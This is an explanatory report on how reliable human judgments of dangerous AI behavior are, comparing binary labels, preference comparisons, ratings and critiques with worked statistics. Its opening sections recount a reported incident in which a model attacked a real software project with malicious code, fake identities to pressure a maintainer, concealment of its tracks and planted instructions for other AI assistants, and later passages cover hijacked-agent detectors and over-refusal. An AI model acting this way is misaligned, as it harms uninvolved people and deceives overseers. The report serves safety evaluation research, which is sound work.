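# Which human judgments about dangerous AI behavior are reliable

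## Four ways of asking people whether AI behavior is dangerous

Companies that build AI systems, and the institutes that test them, depend on people, whom researchers call annotators, to judge what those systems do. The judgments become training data, evidence in safety reviews and the standard against which developers check automated monitors. They come in four main formats. A binary safety label is a yes-or-no answer to whether an output or a whole session transcript is unsafe or breaks a stated rule. A preference comparison is a choice of the better or safer of two outputs. A scalar rating is a number on a fixed scale, for example for severity or likelihood of harm. A written critique explains in ordinary language what is wrong with an output and why.

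Much annotation deals with everyday faults such as rudeness or factual slips. Some deals with catastrophe-relevant behavior, which is behavior related to very large or irreversible harm, such as sabotage, deception, or help with weapons that could kill many people. A format that works well for rudeness may not work for catastrophe-relevant behavior, because annotators see few examples of it, their mistakes can do great harm, and they often cannot identify it from the text they are shown. A case from July 2026 had all three of these features.

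### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, each with a task such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, the testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff investigated and found that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had targeted a real open-source software project.

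The model had researched the project's maintainers, who decide which code goes in. It submitted a malicious code change and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Across all the runs, AISI's reviewers catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

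The transcript is also hard to judge because Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise, when they were real people who had nothing to do with it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the model did not have good grounds for this belief.

### One transcript, four kinds of answer

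An annotator who knew these facts and had to give a binary label would answer "unsafe". Such labels are quick to give and easy to count, and developers use them to train safety classifiers, which are models that flag unsafe inputs, outputs or actions. But a binary label doesn't record how unsafe the behavior was. Järviniemi and colleagues also used a binary label when they replayed the incident in simulation, with ten models and 225 runs for each. They had another AI model sort the runs into five categories of behavior, then merged the categories into a yes or no answer to whether the model continued the attack. Completing a harmful action, attempting one and merely preparing one all counted as "yes", which covered 42% of the runs. In the "no" runs, models that stopped attacking typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, so a classifier trained on these labels would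 be trained on that conduct as an example of safe behavior.

The answer also depends on which actions the rule prohibits. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the same researchers tracked five stages, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in none, but every model often investigated outsiders. Many of GPT-5.5's runs would therefore be unsafe under a rule against investigating outsiders, but all would be safe under a rule against trying to deliver malicious code.

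An annotator needs a second output to make a preference comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues print two suitable excerpts from scenarios in which neither model delivered an attack. Mythos 5 was stuck because it could not get a working email address or a GitHub account. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, wrote that such an attack was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". A binary label for delivered attacks would be the same for both runs. An annotator comparing them would pick Opus 5 at once, and the choice would record an important difference, since a model that stops only because of practical obstacles may well continue when those obstacles are easier to overcome.

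Developers use comparisons mainly to train reward models. A reward model learns to give the preferred output of each pair the higher score, and developers then train another model to produce outputs that score well. But a comparison only ranks the two outputs. Suppose an annotator compares the July transcript with one in which the model submitted the same malicious code but created no fake accounts. The annotator must choose one attack as safer, and the answer doesn't show that both are unacceptable.

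A scalar rating can record that, provided everyone knows what the number measures. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, the July transcript belongs near 0 if annotators rate the harm that followed, but it might deserve an 8 if they rate what the code could have done had the maintainer accepted it. Two annotators who fully agree on the facts may therefore answer 2 and 8. AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause harm, and added that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

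Reviewers use ratings to rank incidents by severity and to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold. The scale often uses words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on claims graded with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely"; for example, it rates severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment in Anthropic's models as very unlikely. (AISI (2026) defines a model as aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.) A stated probability is also a scalar rating, with the advantage that someone can later compare it with what happened, at least if the event is common enough to count. Ratings don't include the reasons for them, so a reader who sees an 8 cannot tell whether the annotator was thinking of the malicious code or the fake accounts.

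A written critique gives the grounds for a judgment. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and explained what is wrong with each. Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human developers use such assistants. It noted that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. It took timestamps from 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year was 2026. It also argued that the exercise had to have a way in and that this was the only one left, which assumes the point in dispute.

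A second reviewer can check each of these points, which makes critiques useful in incident reviews. Critiques can also help other annotators, who read them before giving their own label or choice. But critiques have no common measure, so two critiques of two incidents do not settle which incident was worse, and nobody can average them or train an ordinary classifier on them without first turning them into labels or scores. In practice, people mix the formats. For example, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior severe, which is a rating, because the model used fake identities to submit malicious code, which is a very short critique.

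### Rare, high-stakes and hard to assess

The July transcript was difficult in three separate ways, and a format may cope with one of them and fail at another.

Dangerous behavior is usually rare. The share of all cases that are truly dangerous is the base rate, and it depends heavily on where one looks. In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) contained unsanctioned actions, but the conditions were permissive, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. The share can be far smaller elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, prompted by incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found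 four incidents, all already known, or about one per 120 million transcripts. An earlier scan of some 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. People could not have done this review themselves, since reading the 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The rarity of dangerous behavior also makes research harder, because anyone who wants to test annotators on real cases has very few to show them.

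High stakes change what counts as a good annotator. An annotator can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm about a safe one. An average over many cases is a fair summary of someone's work when errors do little harm, but a poor one when a single miss can do irreversible damage. An annotator who is right 99 times in 100 is excellent or useless depending on which case they got wrong. The July attack was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install, so one wrong approval can expose everyone who installs it. A maintainer reviewing a code change made the decisive judgment and got it right.

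A case is hard to assess if the annotator cannot tell what happened, or if the answer depends on future events. An annotator who had only the July transcript would have read repeatedly that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that even the summaries the model wrote to keep track of its long session used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. To correct the error, an annotator had to look outside the transcript, at the project itself and at how AISI had designed the range. No record could show whether models would do such things in ordinary use, and AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely that was.

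These difficulties can occur separately. A request for help with a nerve agent may be rare and high-stakes but easy for a chemist to recognize. Nearly everyone who reads a long piece of software may miss a subtle mistake in it, even if such mistakes are common and do little harm.

### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. Accuracy is how often their answers match the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the judgments being tested. Researchers can measure agreement whenever two people have judged the same items, but measuring accuracy requires the ground truth, which they often lack for dangerous behavior.

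Annotators can agree completely and still be wrong. For example, two annotators might read 20 transcripts, ten of which contain an attack on a real outsider. Both consider a transcript safe if the model writes that its target is simulated. The model writes this in six of the ten attacks, so both annotators label those six safe. Both also label one harmless session dangerous because it is full of hacking jargon.

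| | Both answer "unsafe" | Both answer "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a real outsider (10) | 4 | 6 misses |
| No such attack (10) | 1 false alarm | 9 |

The two annotators agree on all 20 transcripts and are right about 13. They miss six attacks, even though their precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, is four out of five. A third annotator using the same rule of thumb would make the result look more reliable but would miss the same six attacks.

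The usual statistic for agreement on labels is kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each annotator in the example flags five of 20 transcripts. If each had picked five at random, they would still have agreed on 62.5% of the transcripts on average, mostly because both would have left the same ones unflagged. Kappa is the agreement above this chance level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two annotators score 1. If they had each flagged five but agreed on only 18 of the 20 transcripts, kappa would be 0.73. Because the correction depends on how often annotators answer "unsafe", kappa can give odd results when dangerous cases are very rare.

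For ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose annotators' scores on a ten-point scale are typically off by one point. If the transcripts range from harmless help to the July attack, and their true severities typically lie three points from the average, the ICC is 0.9, because real differences contribute a variance of 9 and annotator error contributes 1. If the same annotators, working just as carefully, rate only attempted supply-chain attacks whose true severities typically lie half a point from their average, the ICC falls to 0.2. A low ICC on a batch of similar cases therefore doesn't prove that the raters did poor work. The ICC also stays high if all the raters score every item three points too low, so a high value doesn't prove that they were right.

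Validity is whether the question annotators answer captures the property of interest. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its session to add facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four such additions, when asked directly, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Annotators could unanimously and accurately label those answers "safe". But when the researchers let the model carry on with its task instead, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. Labels on its answers would have measured how it responds to questions, which was a poor guide to what it did.

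Labels on behavior can have a similar flaw. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never delivered attacks in the simulated scenarios, and a "safe" label on those runs would be correct. But these models also wrote far more often that they suspected their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from that suspicion.

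## What statistical theory predicts for each format

Half of the 20 transcripts in the last example contained an attack. In a real collection, perhaps one transcript in thousands or millions is dangerous. This rarity affects each of the four formats differently, and much of the effect follows from simple probability.

### Binary labels when dangerous cases are rare

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Annotators catch 90% of the dangerous transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones, which gives 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Only about 0.9% of their flags are right, so a classifier trained on these flags would learn mostly from false alarms. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the annotators still label about 99% of the transcripts correctly. Someone who labeled every transcript "safe" without reading it would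 be correct on 99.99%.

Even if the annotators caught all 100 dangerous transcripts, precision would rise only to 1%. For half of their flags to be right, they could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 safe transcripts.

Now suppose that two such annotators label the whole collection separately. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one of them on a transcript makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree on 98% of the transcripts. However, two people who each flagged about 1% at random would also agree on 98%, so kappa is only 0.008. The same two annotators would get very different results at other base rates:

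| Base rate | Precision of each annotator | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 97.9% | 0.42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 98.0% | 0.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 98.0% | 0.008 |

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this is a fault in kappa. Gwet objects that kappa's correction for chance treats every rating as if the annotator had made it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are nearly all alike. The low kappa in the example does show that a flag from one annotator is a poor guide to whether the other will flag the same transcript, but it doesn't show that the annotators were careless. Kappa becomes meaningless when chance agreement is close to 100%, as it was for one collection of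 malicious-code requests in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which had five AI models sort the prompts. All 320 prompts in that collection received the same consensus label, and the models agreed 98.9% of the time.

Kappa can even be higher for the less useful pair of annotators. If errors are independent, the two annotators both flag about 181 transcripts, of which 81 are dangerous. Requiring two flags raises precision from 0.9% to 45% but misses nine more dangerous transcripts. If the annotators made identical mistakes, as in the earlier example, kappa would be 1, but the second flag would add no information.

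Two 2026 studies illustrate the effect, though with automated detectors rather than people. Both calculated precision, the share of alerts that are correct, at low base rates, using error rates measured on test sets with many more positive cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined detectors of AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. One detector gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88% of the time. At its working threshold, it caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones. If half of all sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 80%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

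Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless ones that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

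Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked language models to find covert manipulation in other models' outputs. One kind was "safetyism", in which a model refuses legitimate questions as unsafe. When half of the outputs contained it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a precision of 82%. It caught 99% of the cases but also flagged 24% of the clean outputs, which implies a precision of about 18% at a base rate of 5%. OpenAI's o3 was more cautious when the researchers did not name the kind of manipulation. It flagged only 3% of clean outputs but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, and its precision would still be below 2% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

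### What a clean test proves

Developers also use binary labels to estimate how often a model fails. The simplest way is to count the flags and correct for annotator error. If annotators catch a share c of the failures and wrongly flag a share f of everything else, and the true failure rate is p, then

share flagged = f + (c − f) × p

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to correct tests scored by an imperfect AI judge, after estimating c and f on a small set of outputs with known answers. The method suits common failures better than rare ones. In the example above, annotators flag 1.0089% of the transcripts, and they would flag 1.0000% if none were dangerous. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimate of f would be larger than that difference.

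For rare failures, testers usually check each flag and report the number of confirmed failures, which is often zero. Suppose a model fails at rate p and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If 30,000 correctly labeled outputs include zero failures, the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

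If annotators confirm only a share c of the failures, each test reveals one with probability c × p, and the bound becomes 3/(c × n). When they miss half, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000, and the testers need 60,000 outputs to restore it to 1 in 10,000. Misses at every stage lower c, including real failures that a second reviewer dismisses as false alarms.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists methods for showing that an animal population is free of disease even when tests miss some infections. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a COVID-19 survey in England, assumed that home swabs would detect 65% of infections. It calculated that 476 negative tests in a district would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above puts that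 limit at about 1%, or 0.6% for a perfect test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 174, which is useful for ruling out common failures. But a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass such a test about 95% of the time.

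The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but many prompts are variations on a few templates. Kaur estimates that if prompts come in groups of ten whose results have a correlation of 0.1, each prompt provides only about half as much information as an independent one. The 30,000 outputs are then equivalent to roughly 16,000 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles, even before allowing for missed failures. The bound also doesn't cover users who make different kinds of requests from those in the test.

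A reported zero therefore needs a lot of explanation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers published. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's came from a set of challenges with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither company's number of attempts can simply be used as n in the formula.

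### Comparisons and the missing zero point

The standard way to turn preference comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Annotators choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, and 88% of the time if it is two points ahead. Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes the scores from the text.

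Adding the same constant to both scores has no effect:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

Adding the same constant c to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine c. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. This doesn't matter for many purposes, but it means that comparisons alone cannot establish which outputs are safe. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 could belong to three harmless recipes or to three sets of instructions for making a nerve agent. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant by making the scores sum to zero, so a positive score means only that an output is better than the average of its set.

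Some other judgment has to supply the zero point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds the option of rejecting a response, so that a positive score means "acceptable". *Safe RLHF* (2023) collects safe and unsafe labels alongside the comparisons, and treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a problem with combining the two formats. Ten responses give 45 possible comparisons but only ten labels, so the comparisons dominate the training. When two responses are both harmless, the model must still score one as less safe than the other, and it may score that one as unsafe. The paper includes an example of a response labeled safe that the older method scored as unsafe.

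Rarity is also a problem for comparisons. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is dangerous, about 1 in 5,000 random pairs contains exactly one dangerous output (2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), and nearly all the rest contain two safe ones. Only one pair in 100 million contains two dangerous outputs, so annotators would almost never judge which of two dangerous behaviors is worse. Developers can choose suspicious outputs to compare instead, but someone has to find them first, which is the original labeling problem.

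Even the useful pairs may provide little information about severity. If annotators always reject the dangerous output, a larger gap between the scores always fits their choices slightly better, so the data show that the gap is large but not how large. A forced choice also discards the annotator's doubts. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that a confident choice and an undecided person's choice look identical in the record.

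The model can fail in a more basic way if annotators notice different things in different pairs. They might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits these choices, because the three score differences must add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this to test whether any set of scores fits the comparisons. However, biased comparisons can pass the test if the bias is consistent. For example, if annotators always favor concise answers when they have not read carefully, a set of scores may fit their choices perfectly but rank a concise dangerous answer above a long safe one.

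### When comparisons work best

One clear advantage of comparisons is that an annotator's leniency cancels out. Suppose two outputs have severities of 4 and 6, and a lenient annotator perceives them as 1 and 3. With a cutoff of 5, a neutral annotator flags only the second output and the lenient annotator flags neither. But both annotators agree on which output is worse.

Comparisons also produce fine-grained rankings with fewer judgments. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models people who agree completely on the order of n items but have different thresholds for a positive rating. The first person's ratings divide the items into two groups, and each further person can split a group only if their threshold falls between two of its items. Because nobody knows the thresholds in advance, the number of people needed for a nearly perfect ranking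 grows in proportion to n². The number of judgments needed to sort the items by comparisons grows only in proportion to n × log n. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,000,000 people versus 10,000 comparisons.

The model favors comparisons because it assumes that anyone can order two items correctly, however close they are. It also describes a task that safety work may not need. If everyone applied the same threshold without mistakes, 1,000 yes-or-no labels would be enough to separate the safe outputs from the unsafe ones.

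Comparisons help most when every output would get the same label, as with the Mythos 5 and Opus 5 runs that delivered no attack. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) constructs cases in which every quality label is positive and therefore uninformative, but preferences between the same samples still provide plenty of information.

### Ratings and the annotator's personal scale

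A simple model of a scalar rating has three parts:

rating = offset + slope × true severity + error

The offset is the annotator's general strictness or leniency. The slope is how much the rating changes when true severity rises by one point, and the error is whatever varies unpredictably from one output to the next. *Exposía* (2026), which deals with grading students' research proposals, gives a real example of an offset. On one criterion, one group of graders scored about 0.3 points lower on average than the other, and most disagreements were between neighboring points on the scale.

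A low slope compresses an annotator's ratings into a narrower range. An annotator with an offset of 3 and a slope of 0.4 rates a harmless output 3 and the worst possible output 7. If a company sends every output rated 8 or above to a senior reviewer, this annotator will never trigger a review, however well they understand the danger.

Compression also makes errors more likely to reverse the order of two outputs. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and two outputs differ by two points in true severity. An annotator with a slope of 1 gives the worse output the higher rating about 92% of the time. With a slope of 0.4, this falls to about 71%. The top of the scale compresses everyone's ratings in a similar way, because an accident that could kill thousands and one that could kill millions may both get a 10.

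Researchers can correct for personal scales by subtracting each annotator's average and rescaling the ratings to a common spread. This works if the annotators see similar outputs. If one annotator receives a more dangerous batch, the correction removes the real difference in danger along with any difference in strictness. A shared set of reference outputs would avoid this, but it would need to include severe cases whose severity is known, and these are scarce.

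The usual remedy for random error is to average ratings from several annotators. If their errors are independent, the average of ten ratings has an error about a third as large as that of a single rating. But suppose nine annotators rate an output 1, and the tenth notices a hidden backdoor and rates it 10. The average is 1.9, so the output ranks as less severe than one that all ten rate 2. In a model that assumes random error, the tenth rating counts as a large error, although it was the only correct one.

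Using the highest rating instead of the average produces more false alarms. If each annotator independently gives an alarming score to 1% of harmless outputs, a panel of ten will give at least one alarming score to nearly 10% of them. Ratings alone can't distinguish an annotator who found a backdoor from one who misread the output, so it would be better to ask anyone who gives an alarming score for a reason.

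### What one flaw establishes

A written critique gives that reason, and other people can check it. Suppose each of the 10,089 flags in the first example came with a critique, and a second reviewer compared each critique with the record. If the reviewer kept all 90 real cases and wrongly upheld only one false alarm in 1,000, about 100 flags would remain, and 90 of them would be right. The ten dangerous transcripts that the annotators missed would have no critique to check.

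One confirmed flaw can therefore establish danger, because a single line of malicious code makes a program unsafe no matter how many other lines are harmless. The absence of critiques establishes little, since a reviewer would have to rule out every possible flaw to show that the program is safe. Similarly, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that absolute proof that a population is free of an infection would require a perfect test on every individual.

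How strongly a reviewer's silence suggests that an output is safe depends on how often the reviewer would have reported a flaw if there were one. Kaur's formula for test procedures applies equally well to reviewers. Suppose a reviewer reports a flaw in 90% of dangerous outputs and in 10% of safe ones. The reviewer is then silent on 10% of dangerous outputs and 90% of safe ones, so silence divides the odds of danger by nine. If another reviewer finds only 20% of the real flaws and never reports a false one, silence reduces the odds by a fifth. Silence is hard to interpret when the reviewer's detection rate is unknown, so testers would need to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewer finds.

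The asymmetry is weaker when the question is how often a model fails. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, in a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful output provides about 26 times as much evidence as a test with none. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a test with no harmful outputs is the stronger evidence, because about five would be expected at that rate. In that case, a single harmful output also favors the lower rate, though it still proves that the model can fail.

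### The numbers theory cannot supply

The 90% and 1% in the first example were chosen for convenience, and the results depend heavily on them. If annotators wrongly flagged 0.01% of safe transcripts instead of 1%, precision would be 47% instead of 0.9%. We need studies of real annotators, not just probability theory, to find out which figure is closer to the truth for people reading transcripts of sabotage or deception, how often two annotators make the same mistake, and how strongly a particular person compresses a scale. We also need them to test the formulas' assumption that error rates stay fixed as the base rate falls, which may not hold for people.

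## How often annotators agree on safety labels

In recent studies, two people who labeled the same AI outputs for safety usually agreed on 85% to 93% of them, and kappa was mostly between 0.55 and 0.8. These figures depend heavily on which outputs the researchers chose. Most of the agreement is on safe outputs, so the figures are a poor measure of agreement on dangerous ones.

### Agreement on safe replies and on harmful ones

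In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, with replies from seven open models. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labeled 1,535 of the replies (3.7%) harmful. To check the judge, two people each labeled the same 1,050 pairs, deciding whether each reply complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66.

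However, one of them flagged 161 replies and the other only 103. Together with the agreement rate, these totals imply the following counts:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| First annotator: safe | 10 | 879 |

Of the 171 replies that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 93 (54%). Most of their agreement was on the 879 replies that both considered safe. The first annotator flagged 90% of the replies that the second did, but the second flagged only 58% of those that the first did. Careless mistakes would probably have been more evenly divided between them, so the second annotator seems to have had a narrower idea of harm.

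Harmful pairs were also much more common in the sample the two people judged than in the corpus. The AI judge flagged 15.5% of the sample, about four times its rate overall. If flagged pairs had been as rare in the sample as in the corpus, and the two people had judged flagged and unflagged pairs as before, the published figures imply that their raw agreement would have risen to 95–97%, while kappa would have fallen to 0.46–0.65.

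A similar calculation changes the meaning of a result in *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Three people relabeled 152 replies that another AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had already labeled, half of them as unsafe. On average, they changed 11.33% of the "unsafe" labels to "safe" but fewer than 2% of the "safe" labels to "unsafe". (The printed counts of 7, 5 and 15 changes out of 76 average 11.8%.) The researchers conclude that the judge is stricter than people, and so errs on the side of caution.

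This may not hold where unsafe replies are rare. Suppose the judge screened 10,000 replies and flagged 100. At the study's rates, people would agree with about 88 of the flags, but they would also consider about 170 of the other 9,900 replies unsafe. The judge would miss about two-thirds of the replies that people consider unsafe. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on four changed labels out of 228. The three annotators also wrote the study, which used the judge to score their own method.

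### The re-annotation of WildGuardMix

For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%, or 27.5% in total.

The researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts, so this result doesn't mean that a quarter of the dataset's labels are wrong. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and, from the rest, kept only prompts to which the classifiers gave, on average, a 35% to 65% probability of harm. (An appendix instead describes the prompts as ones that a strong safety classifier got wrong, which would also make them borderline.) About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, and such prompts often hide a harmful request inside a story or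 a role-play. If one prompt in 20 were this difficult and the students kept the labels on all the others, they would change about 1.4% of the dataset's labels.

The students also disagreed with one another. They rated each prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", and the researchers merged these ratings into two labels. On the 225 prompts that more than one student rated, kappa for the merged labels was 0.55. If the students used the two labels about equally often, two students rating the same prompt disagreed roughly 22% of the time. In that case, replacing one student's labels with another's would change nearly as many labels as replacing the original labels did.

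Neither set of labels is the ground truth, so the 27.5% is not an error rate. The students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt, and automated labelers produced the original labels. Some evidence favors the students' labels. They changed 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful but only 7.0% of the plain ones, as one would expect if disguised requests had fooled the automated labelers. A classifier trained on the students' labels also scored slightly higher than one trained on the original labels for the same prompts (0.811 against 0.800 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms). But the gain is small, and F1 only measures agreement with the labels in a test set.

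### Agent actions and reasoning traces

In published figures, annotator agreement is about as high for AI agents, which act by clicking buttons or running commands, as it is for chat. This may be surprising, because an annotator can read most chat replies in a minute, while judging an agent also requires working out what each action did.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate smartphones. Two experts sorted 158 actions into safe, unsafe and not useful, and agreed on 86.1% of them. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged the safety of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.76. In *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled individual sentences in models' written reasoning. They chose from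 16 labels, such as "refusal suppression" for a sentence in which the model sees that it should refuse but continues anyway. Two groups of four annotators had kappas of 0.74 and 0.80.

But all three teams made the task easier. Tang and colleagues showed the experts a single decision and an explicit rule about what the agent was allowed to do. The annotators in *AURA-Eval* discussed the definitions beforehand, and each judged only one aspect of an item. Kakkar and colleagues used a screening test to choose eight annotators from 12 candidates. They also seem to have measured agreement on the same 691 sentences they used to develop the labels. Every reasoning trace in their dataset was at least partly harmful, so nobody had to find a harmful trace among harmless ones. Searching the long July 2026 transcript for a few bad actions would be a very different task.

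In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people reviewed whole episodes of agents using tools. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the agent had misused a tool, 91.5% on the risk of its tool calls and only 49.6% on how helpful it had been. The 98.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they flagged misuse, since two annotators who rarely flag anything can agree that often by chance.

The third option that Tang and colleagues offered is also useful because it separates safe choices from failures to do anything useful. One agent they tested, AutoGLM 9B, took an unsafe action in only 9.5% of risky situations, so a binary label would make it look fairly safe. But it made the safe choice in only 19.0% of them. In the remaining situations it did nothing useful, much like the Mythos 5 run that stalled because it had no email address.

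### How the choice of items affects agreement

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used bilingual annotators to check replies in 12 South Asian languages. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) had two people choose the right response to requests and answers involving images. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people judge whether prompts and replies broke a particular rule. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gave annotators unusually long definitions.

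| Study | Items | Annotators | Format | Share judged dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 1,050 chat replies | 2 | Binary | 10% and 15% | 92.6% agreement, kappa 0.66 |
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | 152 chat replies | 3 (authors) | Binary | 50% (AI judge) | 11.33% of "unsafe" and under 2% of "safe" labels changed |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 225 borderline prompts | 6 students, at least 2 per prompt | Four-point scale, merged into two labels | Not given | Kappa 0.55 |
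| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Part of a sample of 3,000 chat replies | 18 in total | Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous | 18.7% of all replies (AI judge) | Agreement score 0.67 |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | 27,819 judgments of requests and answers | 2 | Allow, warn, review or refuse | "Refuse" for 14% of agreed items | 85.5% agreement |
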